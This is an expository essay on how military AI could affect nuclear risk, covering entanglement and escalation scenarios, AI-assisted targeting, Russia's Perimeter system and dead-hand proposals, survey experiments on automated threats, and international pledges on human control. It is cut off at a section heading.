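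Land-based missiles with several independently targeted warheads came close to this worst case. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. An attacker that sends two warheads to each silo has a 96% chance of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker has to fire all 100 missiles to hit 50 silos. It destroys 48 and has no missiles left, while the defender still has 52.

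If each missile carries ten warheads, an attacker with 100 missiles can hit all 100 of the defender's silos using only 20 of them. It destroys 96 and has 80 missiles left against the defender's four. Each side would then have a strong incentive to fire first, or to launch on warning. In practice, submarines and bombers would make this result less extreme, but the new warheads still make the same number of missiles a much greater threat.

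Multiple warheads also helped missiles get past defences, which preserved the ability to retaliate. But several warheads aimed at a single target could do this too. Jervis reports that many analysts therefore accepted multiple warheads but opposed the ability to send each one to a different target. Designers of military AI may face similar choices, since software that watches from orbit for missile launches does not also have to search forests for mobile launchers.

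Submarine-launched missiles had nearly the opposite effect. When one side builds more missile submarines, its rival's submarines are no easier to find, so the rival has no military need to build more in response. Jervis thought the safest of his imagined worlds would be one in which two powers relied on missile submarines, could not easily find each other's, and did not believe in limited nuclear war.

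This advantage partly disappeared as guidance improved. In 1978 Jervis thought that submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. Lieber and Press showed that by 2017 a single American submarine warhead was likely to destroy a hardened silo. The submarines still protected their owner's ability to retaliate, but their missiles now threatened the other side's ability to do so. A software update could likewise turn a purely defensive AI system into a threat, and a rival would find that change much harder to detect.

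The electronic locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links, created even less reason to compete. A lock makes unauthorised use harder but doesn't help its owner destroy anything, so a country gains from fitting one whether or not its rival does. However, a lock could prevent retaliation if an attack killed everyone who had the codes. A government that fears losing its leaders in an attack may therefore see locks as a danger, which gives some support to Horowitz's argument about confidence.

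Horowitz would like to find an equivalent for AI that rivals could share because it improves safety without making weapons more effective. He admits it is unclear how this could work. A test that exposes errors in a missile-warning classifier makes the classifier both safer and more effective, so a government might hesitate to give the test to an adversary.

### Do arms races cause wars?

Jervis warns that an arms race may not have caused the war that follows it, because growing hostility can be a symptom of a conflict as well as its cause. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. He argues that their threats mostly revealed aims that were already incompatible. Japan was willing to risk defeat to keep its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance.

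Historians can disagree about whether a war was accidental even when they have ample records. Patrice Higonnet argued that neither Britain nor France wanted the Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763, and that their attempts to settle a minor dispute accidentally enlarged it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the start, and that each side began with small moves because it expected an easy victory.

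The problem remains even when we count many cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 rivalries, 50 are bitter and 50 are mild. Forty of the bitter rivalries and ten of the mild ones involve an arms race. War breaks out in 40% of the bitter rivalries and 10% of the mild ones, whether or not the rivals race. As a result, 17 of the 50 rivalries with an arms race end in war (34%), compared with eight of the 50 without one (16%). Rivals that race go to war about twice as often, even though racing caused none of the wars.

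A researcher could compare only rivalries that were equally bitter, but bitterness is hard to measure and can change during a race. Competition can also deepen a conflict that began for other reasons. Jervis notes that leaders find it harder to retreat once they have committed money and prestige to a dispute. American intelligence analysts made a similar point in 1953 about using military pressure to bring about an armistice in Korea. They thought the communist governments would probably agree if they faced a clear choice before an attack, but would find it much harder to give way once one had begun.

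The bias can also run in the other direction. If a country arms because it expects an attack and its new weapons deter the attacker, the record contains an arms race and no war, and nobody can observe the war the weapons prevented. This makes the nuclear powers' history especially hard to interpret. They have competed for decades without a nuclear war, which could mean that their weapons deterred one, that the competition mattered less than people feared, or that they were lucky.

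## Could AI in a conventional war lead to nuclear use?

A conventional war between nuclear-armed rivals could turn nuclear. Most military AI serves conventional fighting, where it finds targets, steers drones and helps plan air strikes. It can still raise nuclear risk because conventional and nuclear forces share satellites, networks and bases, which specialists call entanglement. An attack on one force can therefore look like an attack on the other.

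### Weapons and satellites with two jobs

*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) gives examples of entanglement from all three countries. American early-warning satellites and radars look for nuclear attacks but also warn defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might attack the radars to protect its satellites. China's DF-26 intermediate-range missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

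Attacking such a target could lead to nuclear use even if the attacker only wanted to win the conventional war. Russia or China might fear losing its nuclear weapons and disperse them, threaten to use them or, at worst, fire first. The United States has less reason to fear a disarming attack, but it might see an attack on its warning satellites as preparation for a nuclear strike. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking those satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defences in Europe. He says that to Americans "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war".

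In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes another danger, which he calls the damage-limitation window. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they were launched, and it would need many of the same sensors to find them. If China began attacking those sensors, American leaders might want to strike its launchers while they could still find them. Acton doubts that such a strike could eliminate China's or Russia's ability to retaliate, but a president might not know how unlikely it was to succeed.

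The overlap has grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. Acton (2019) writes in *For Better or For Worse* that cost-cutting after the Cold War left American nuclear command with fewer backups, while all three countries developed conventional war plans that include attacks on command systems. New weapons can also make a nuclear warning sensor a target in a conventional war. Warning radars can hardly detect long-range glide weapons, so satellites would probably be the best way to detect their launch. If the United States fields conventional glide weapons, it will have a new reason to attack Russian and Chinese warning satellites.

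Russian and Chinese specialists generally don't consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk. Acton and his co-authors think this belief makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who don't expect misunderstandings take fewer precautions in peacetime and are readier to assume the worst in a war. China may prefer to keep its nuclear and conventional forces mixed, since the fear of hitting a nuclear missile could deter attacks on its conventional ones.

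### How a war over Taiwan could go nuclear

If China invaded Taiwan and the United States intervened, DF-26 missiles might hit American bases. Software at an American headquarters could then merge satellite images with intercepted signals and put a DF-26 launcher at the top of the day's target list. Even if it identified the launcher correctly, it could not determine whether the missile carried a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A more accurate image classifier would not help, because the warhead is hidden inside the missile.

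People could stop the sequence here. Before the war, planners could have marked every unit that might have a nuclear role, so that any proposal to strike one went to a senior commander. Without that mark, stopping the sequence depends on the officer who approves the strike, who may have a few minutes and a recommendation that covers only the launcher's conventional value.

The strike goes ahead and also destroys a communications post that serves a nuclear brigade nearby. That night, American forces disable a Chinese warning satellite so that it can't detect conventional glide weapons. Both attacks have a conventional purpose, but officers in Beijing don't know what the Americans meant to hit. Within a day they have lost a launcher that may have been nuclear, contact with a nuclear unit and part of their warning network, and an attack meant to disarm China could begin in much the same way.

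Chinese commanders could still stop the sequence by checking whether their other nuclear forces are safe, and by waiting. They can risk waiting if they are confident that enough weapons would survive, and AI that tracks nuclear forces would make this moment more dangerous by weakening that confidence. Without it, they might send mobile launchers out of their bases and prepare to launch under attack, and either step would alarm Washington. Acton thinks China is more likely to adopt a launch-under-attack posture temporarily in a crisis than to maintain it every day.

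Within minutes, American software might spot the launchers leaving and report possible preparations for a nuclear attack. The president could pause strikes on missile units and contact Beijing, or try to destroy the launchers before they scattered, which would be the disarming attack China feared.

The planner, the approving officer, the Chinese commander and the president each have a chance to stop the sequence. Suppose each had an 80% chance of stopping it, independently of the others. All four would then fail 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the time. If haste cut each chance to 50%, all four would fail 6.25% of the time, about 39 times as often. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could add to the danger by rushing people, even if people still made every decision.

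Requiring a human to approve each attack would not prevent this, because a person approves every strike in the Taiwan scenario. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a similar principle, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (Frudd, 2026).

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024), which drew on 15 wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. China's leaders could then use nuclear weapons deliberately to rescue the campaign, even if they had not misread anything. Impending defeat could also make a misreading more likely, because leaders who are already considering nuclear use may be quicker to believe that their missiles are under attack.

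### AI and the pace of the Iran war

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Maven Smart System, which merges data and supports decisions, helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's sources as saying that Maven used the language model Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, and that it turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

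American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a figure of about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave a total of 13,000 for 38 days. The pace therefore fell from over 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of roughly 420 a day over the next 12 days and 280 a day over the last 25.

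The busiest day relied heavily on earlier work. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the campaign followed "months and in some cases years" of planning, according to the news report *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The later pace is better evidence of what Maven can do, but it also depended on the supply of aircraft, weapons and remaining targets. The Pentagon and Maven's maker, Palantir, declined to comment on the software's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). It is hard to say how much time the software saved because there is no comparable campaign fought without AI.

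On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, which Klare cites, reported that investigators had found the United States responsible. According to Al-Monitor, the building had previously been a military complex. People can make this kind of mistake without AI, so the strike alone does not show that software failed. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but in a war with China, a similar mistake about a site's use could lead the United States to destroy part of China's nuclear force.

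A faster campaign gives such mistakes more chances to happen. Suppose that 1% of proposed targets have a nuclear role that the software has missed, and that reviewers catch 90% of these. At 100 proposed targets a day, reviewers would see seven such targets in a week, and the chance of hitting at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. At 400 a day, they would see 28, and the chance would rise to about 95%. To bring the chance back down to 52%, reviewers would have to catch more than 97% of them, and the same staff would have a quarter of the time to review each proposed target.

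The Pentagon wants to move even faster. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots across the armed forces, with a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Korea Times, 2026, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

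The command may not be set up on time. It needs new legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes weak support for it in the annual defence bill in December. Its start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that also may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

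Much of Hegseth's plan concerns how quickly the armed forces buy and adapt equipment, which would not necessarily shorten decisions to fire. His AI strategy memo bears more directly on those decisions. According to Breaking Defense, it includes a project to develop semi-autonomous AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it.

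American forces in the Middle East received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed vessels in 2026, and the Pentagon plans to extend deliveries to the Indo-Pacific, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Underwater drones could cause particular trouble there because, as Acton and colleagues point out, China might not be able to tell whether they were hunting its attack submarines or its nuclear missile submarines. Commanders might also use these drones more aggressively because no crew would be at risk.

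### When spying looks like sabotage

A cyber intrusion could have the same effect in a crisis as the strike on the launcher. Spies and saboteurs both need to get into a network and stay there unnoticed, so a defender who finds unfamiliar code may not know its purpose. Acton and colleagues warn that a state could mistake code that only collects intelligence for a weapon meant to damage its command system.

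Shared networks make this mistake easier to make. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes how the United States is connecting sensors from every part of its armed forces, and warns that integrating the controls for conventional and nuclear weapons can blur the distinction between the two. An intruder trying to track a fleet might enter a system that also carries warnings of nuclear attack.

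A capable AI system could move through connected networks faster than its operators could follow. Even if they had told it to avoid nuclear systems, it might not recognise one. If Beijing then accused Washington of attacking its nuclear command, American officials could sincerely deny any such intention without knowing exactly what their software had done. Defensive AI could add to the confusion if it uncovered years-old spying software in the middle of a crisis, because the defender might mistake that software for the start of a new attack.

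Governments may decide the risk is worth taking. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that cyberattacks on command systems are attractive early in a crisis because the public rarely sees them and the attacker can limit or reverse them. But the victim may not know the damage is reversible. CNAS recommends using AI to strengthen cyber and space defences, partly to give rivals less reason to attack. Keeping nuclear networks separate from conventional ones would also help, but it would require extra equipment and reduce data sharing.

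### RAND's wargame of 2020

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) was an early attempt to study conflict between forces that both rely on AI. Its wargame was set in a future East Asian conflict in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Fukuda recounts the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

In a wargame, China followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew out of range. The game ended without nuclear use,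 though the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. The Japanese and American players mostly had people make the decisions and machines face the danger, while the Chinese players did the reverse. RAND judged the Japanese and American approach less likely to cause escalation, but that approach let China decide when to escalate. A military that worries about losing the initiative in this way has a reason to give machines more control.

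The evidence is thin. RAND calls the report exploratory, and other players might have chosen differently. Because China relied on both machine decisions and crewed vessels, the game can't separate the effects of the two. Fukuda puts less weight on speed than RAND does. He stresses that the players did not understand the AI's choices and found it easy to attack uncrewed craft.

### Could AI keep a war limited?

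AI might also prevent some of the strikes that Acton fears. Better recognition software could stop a pilot from mistaking a nuclear-armed bomber for a conventional one, and a more precise weapon could spare a nuclear communications post beside the intended target. Better intelligence might show that a rival that has dispersed its launchers is not preparing to fire them. But these benefits depend on what commanders ask the software to do. If it ranks targets only by their conventional value, it would help commanders hit entangled targets more efficiently.

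A government that loses a drone may find it easier not to retaliate, because no one has died. In RAND's game, though, the attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better, presumably because killing people is a more serious step. Uncrewed forces could therefore make a first attack more likely, even while making each loss less provocative.

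The war in Ukraine is only partly reassuring. Drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has none, so Russian leaders had no reason to read a drone attack as the prelude to a Ukrainian nuclear strike. In a war between China and the United States, leaders on both sides would have to consider whether a drone attack was the prelude to a nuclear one.

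AI in conventional forces could also prevent a war if it convinced China that an invasion of Taiwan would fail. If China invaded anyway and AI helped to defeat it, Chinese leaders would face the situation that, in Cancian's war games, created the most pressure to use nuclear weapons. In those games, American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade China from nuclear use. A faster air campaign would leave less time for diplomacy unless commanders deliberately slowed their strikes.

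## Would automatic retaliation deter an attack?

An enemy that cannot destroy every submarine and mobile launcher might try instead to kill the few people who can order them to fire. Automatic retaliation is meant to make that pointless. A government sets up a system, often called a dead hand, that will launch nuclear weapons, or release the authority to launch them, under defined conditions. The Soviet Union built the only well-documented one, Perimeter.

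### How Perimeter works

Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s, and it went on combat duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who helped perfect it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the system in detail, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff, the top military body, has to switch the system on by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Equipment at the station then monitors its link to the General Staff and checks for nuclear explosions nearby. If the link breaks and the equipment detects explosions, it composes a launch order and transmits it to rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order by radio, and the nuclear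 missiles fire without any help from their crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test of the system that at first seemed unremarkable. A communications rocket took off from Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test site, and relayed a launch order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on how much of the launch process is left to humans. Blair writes that a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else is automated. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, possibly a 25-year-old junior officer, who decides whether to press the button. If the link to the General Staff still works and there are no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour,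 the system shuts down. Ford and Andersen, in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, describe a machine that launches the missiles by itself.

Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If sending the order is one of the team's mechanical procedures, anyone who can refuse to do it has a veto. But few officers would use that veto if contact with Moscow had been lost and the instruments showed nuclear explosions.

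Andersen reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on combat duty, and that a former commander said in 2018 that it had "even been improved". Ford also believes it remains in service. These statements don't show that the improvements involve AI. Andersen considers the original system so simple that it barely counts as an algorithm.

### Did Perimeter let Soviet leaders wait?

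Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which Yarynich and another source, Zheleznyakov, say that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to restrain its own leaders, or in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he died.

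Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *L* the loss from waiting if it is real, and *W* the loss from launching if it is false. Launching is better than waiting only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*)

If waiting during a real attack would cause as much loss as launching on a false alarm, the leader should launch once the warning is more than 50% likely to be real. If an automatic retaliation system cuts the loss from waiting by 90%, that threshold rises to about 91%.

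The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which fits this account. A secret system can't deter an enemy, but it could still reassure the Soviet leaders, who knew about it. Perimeter also requires explosions, so a false report of incoming missiles, like the one Petrov received in 1983, could not trigger it without other failures.

However, Blair (2014) notes that the Soviet Union also adopted a launch-on-warning policy. Soviet leaders therefore didn't rely on Perimeter enough to give up the option of firing early. The claim that Perimeter restrained them comes from people with ties to the project, who had reason to present it favorably.

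### What Lowther and McGiffin propose

In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin propose a dead hand, a system for automatic retaliation. Soon after taking office, the president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into a system that uses AI to interpret sensor data. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the AI would have no authority of its own, because it would only carry out decisions the president had already made.

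In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response that best matched his or her earlier choice, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the response without a further decision by the president. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary that any strike would bring automatic retaliation.

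Manual mode has advantages even for someone who rejects automatic mode. A president who has considered the options for several hours in peacetime will probably choose better than one who first sees them with only minutes to decide. But a choice made months earlier may not suit the crisis. The attack might not match any of the planned scenarios, or the other government might insist that the launch was an accident. In manual mode the president can take these circumstances into account.

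Lowther and McGiffin compare their system to Perimeter, but as they describe it, automatic mode would act when it detected incoming weapons, without waiting for explosions or for loss of contact with the leadership. It would therefore be exposed to false alarms in a way that Perimeter is not. They would require several differently designed algorithms to agree, and would bring in a person if the algorithms disagreed, but this would not catch an error that all the algorithms shared.

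A safer version would stay inactive while the president or a successor could still communicate, and would need evidence of nuclear explosions on American soil before launching. It would respond more slowly, but speed matters little for a system meant to retaliate after the leaders are dead.

### Why would anyone give up control?

A government might fail to retaliate because its leaders are dead or cut off, or because they decide not to. Automation can address either problem. An off switch doesn't weaken the system in the first case, because nobody can use it. But if the enemy doubts that living leaders would carry out a suicidal threat, an off switch makes the system a weaker deterrent, because the enemy can hope that they will use it.

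Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described this second problem with two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies the idea to automated launch. Unless programmed otherwise, a computer would carry out a threat even when doing so was irrational, so giving it the decision commits a leader more firmly than a speech or a high alert does.

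Automatic retaliation adds most to threats that would otherwise be hard to believe, and many of those serve aggression. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States is already likely enough to deter anyone who weighs the consequences, so making it more certain changes little. But suppose a country threatens to use nuclear weapons to protect land it has just seized. Its opponents may put the chance that it would follow through at 1%, too low to stop them. If automation raised that chance to 50%, they might well back down.

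Automatic retaliation also makes an error harder to stop. If a week-long crisis has a 1% chance of ending in a deliberate nuclear attack, and automatic mode halves that chance, it removes half a percentage point of risk. NORAD spokesmen in 1980 expected equipment errors at a rate that implies about a 5% chance of false data in any week. If people would have recognised every such error, the software would have to reject about nine out of ten by itself to avoid raising the overall risk. Modern equipment may be more reliable, but a crisis produces more confusing data, and the adversary would be trying to interfere with it.

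Two automated systems could also trigger each other. Andersen reports that Michael Klare, a peace studies scholar, has warned of a "flash war" resembling a sudden stock market crash. An American system might misread the movements of submarines and begin preparing a counterstrike, and a Chinese system might respond to those preparations with its own.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Nobody has used an automated launch system to coerce another country, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version they read, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft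 against Russian forces.

In one version of the explicit threat, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically when its warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would carry out the threat and said whether they would support crossing Putin's red line.

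The survey covered 800 members of the public in September 2023. About half read about the automated threat, and the rest read about the threat under human control. On average, the first group put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the second. In the first group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% in the second.

A second survey, of about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made a statistically significant difference to their willingness to back down.

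In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) took part, and each read both forms in random order. The table shows their average answers.

| Question put to MPs | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
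| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made no significant difference to what MPs believed Russia would do, but it made them less willing to defy the threat. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated than when humans controlled it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can reason with, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The results fit both explanations, and with only 117 MPs taking part, the difference could partly be chance.

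In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe the effects as 9 to 13 percentage points and call them "meaningful but modest". The lower figure is the change in the share of MPs who would cross the line, while the higher figure is the change in the public's belief that Russia would launch. Many people did not change their views.

Explicit threats also reduced support for crossing the line, whether or not a computer was in charge. In the first public survey, 54% supported crossing it after the vague warning and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat. But explicit threats made people more fearful of Russia, more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, so a country that won the crisis this way could face a better-armed opponent afterwards.

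None of this directly tests retaliation, because in the scenario Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons first if its invasion met a conventional response. The results are better evidence of whether automation could help an aggressor than of whether it would deter a nuclear attack.

### Could a government bluff?

Survey participants were told that the system was real. An actual government would have trouble proving this to an enemy, because it would not share source code in which the enemy might find a weakness. And if the claim alone frightens opponents, a government has a strong incentive to make it without taking the risk of building the system.

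Schwartz and Horowitz think some claims to have automated retaliation would be more believable than others. A dictator who is known to distrust his officers might plausibly prefer a machine, and so might a leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble. Spies or intercepted messages could provide some evidence of whether a claim is true. A leader caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone next time.

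An opponent doesn't need to be convinced, however. Suppose it thinks that a threat under human control has a 5% chance of being carried out and an automated one 90%. If it gives only a 20% chance that the claim of automation is true, the overall risk is

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 22%

The doubtful claim that retaliation is automatic has more than quadrupled the perceived danger. It can also backfire on the government that makes it, because an opponent that takes it seriously might attack the warning sensors or command links before the system can act, or automate its own forces in reply.

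### What players did when they feared for their networks

Leaders may be most tempted to automate retaliation in a crisis, when they learn that their orders might not get through. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Some teams learned that the neighbour had a cyberweapon that could probably cut off their ability to launch, some had such a weapon themselves, some were in both situations, and some were in neither.

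Fear for their own network did not lead teams to fire first. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of the two crises. In the more serious one, 9% did, and all of those teams had the cyberweapon. Among teams that had the cyberweapon but did not face one themselves, 21% used nuclear weapons. Players whose networks were vulnerable often said this made them more cautious.

Many vulnerable teams looked for a way to retaliate without their network. Some gave launch authority to lower commanders, and others chose automation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces", hoping to deter the neighbour from attacking. Schneider told Andersen that players wanted to automate launch surprisingly often, and that this reflected "wishful thinking about this technology". The study doesn't report how many teams chose automation.

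One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. In the more serious crisis, 82% of the teams that had the cyberweapon but were not vulnerable themselves used it, as did 92% of the teams that had it and were vulnerable. Teams did not play against each other, but if that team had faced one that used the cyberweapon, the cyberattack could have started a nuclear war even though it was intended to prevent one.

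The game is better evidence of what frightened people choose than of what a real cabinet would do. Its designers deliberately exaggerated the danger. Schneider and colleagues say that such an effective cyberweapon is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised network with few backups. Players had about three hours for both crises and did not have to explain how they would build an automatic launch system during one. They ranged from students to senior professionals, and 71% were American.

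Schneider and colleagues recommend command networks with more links and fewer central hubs. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* also argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A dead hand that gathers its sensors and launch orders in one place could become such a node unless its designers built in several independent paths.

### Does the United States need one?

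The United States and the Soviet Union prepared differently for an attack that killed their leaders. American presidents gave senior officers authority to launch if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. According to Blair, such arrangements lasted from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders rejected this approach because it went against their tradition of tight central control. Instead, they automated retaliation.

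Delegation has its own dangers, since an officer could misjudge the situation or exceed his orders. But an officer can also ask whether the explosion was an accident, or whether a broken cable caused the silence from Washington, while a machine checks for these possibilities only if its designers anticipated them.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear weapons, argues that Russia built its automated system, Perimeter, because it has a less professional military and did not trust its people to use the weapons. He says the United States trains its crews to follow a launch order and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, so automation would add a large risk for little benefit. This is a former American official's view of both armed forces. Perimeter reduces the number of people Moscow has to rely on, but it still requires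 trust if an officer in a bunker has to press the button.

The United States also has less to gain from a dead hand because its submarines are so hard to find. Such a system would help only if an attack left submarines or missiles able to fire but nobody able to give the order. Better communications and clear rules of succession would make that situation less likely.

Perimeter is more useful to Russia than a similar system would be to the United States, because Russia's submarines are easier to track and its leaders have long feared a sudden strike on Moscow. It may also make Americans safer, since Russian leaders who trust it to retaliate have less need to act on a doubtful warning. American efforts to jam Perimeter or break into its networks could weaken that trust and make Russian leaders less willing to wait.

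## Can the three powers limit dangerous uses while they compete?

Governments that refuse to slow their development of AI can still agree not to use it for particular tasks. Launching nuclear weapons is the easiest use to rule out, because few officials want a machine to make that decision. The United States, Britain, France and China have all promised to leave it to people, but their promises differ in what they cover, and hardly any are legally binding.

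### What governments promised before 2026

In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the pledge broad, because warning software and AI advisers both inform that decision. The United States included a similar sentence in its Nuclear Posture Review that year. Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI its systems used. These are all statements of policy, which a later government can drop without anyone else's consent.

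Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement did not cover the use of AI to produce the information behind that decision. They signed no treaty, and Biden left office two months later.

In December 2024 the US Congress declared in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". This is domestic law, but Congress worded it as a statement of policy and attached no test or penalty. The statement would be hard to reconcile with the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, although a supporter could argue that the president's choice to switch the system on is a positive human action.

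Senator Mark Kelly introduced two more bills in June 2026, including the Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act. Both are meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had not passed either by late November, according to Frudd.

### The UN resolution

Most UN members wanted a broader rule. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), known as resolution 80/23, passed on 1 December by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. This covers radars, satellites and radio links as well as the launch decision. The resolution is not binding.

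Every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026). The United States voted against it. Its best-documented objection concerns a separate resolution on military AI in general. American diplomats said that resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Association links both votes to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI.

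A nuclear-armed government could also object to resolution 80/23 for reasons unrelated to AI. The General Assembly reaffirmed in the resolution's opening lines that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence are usually reluctant to endorse. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state wants to let machines launch nuclear missiles.

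The general resolution passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations, with Russia and the United States voting against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained. The Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, so Russia and the United States were rejecting even a modest process.

### Two agreements in Shenzhen

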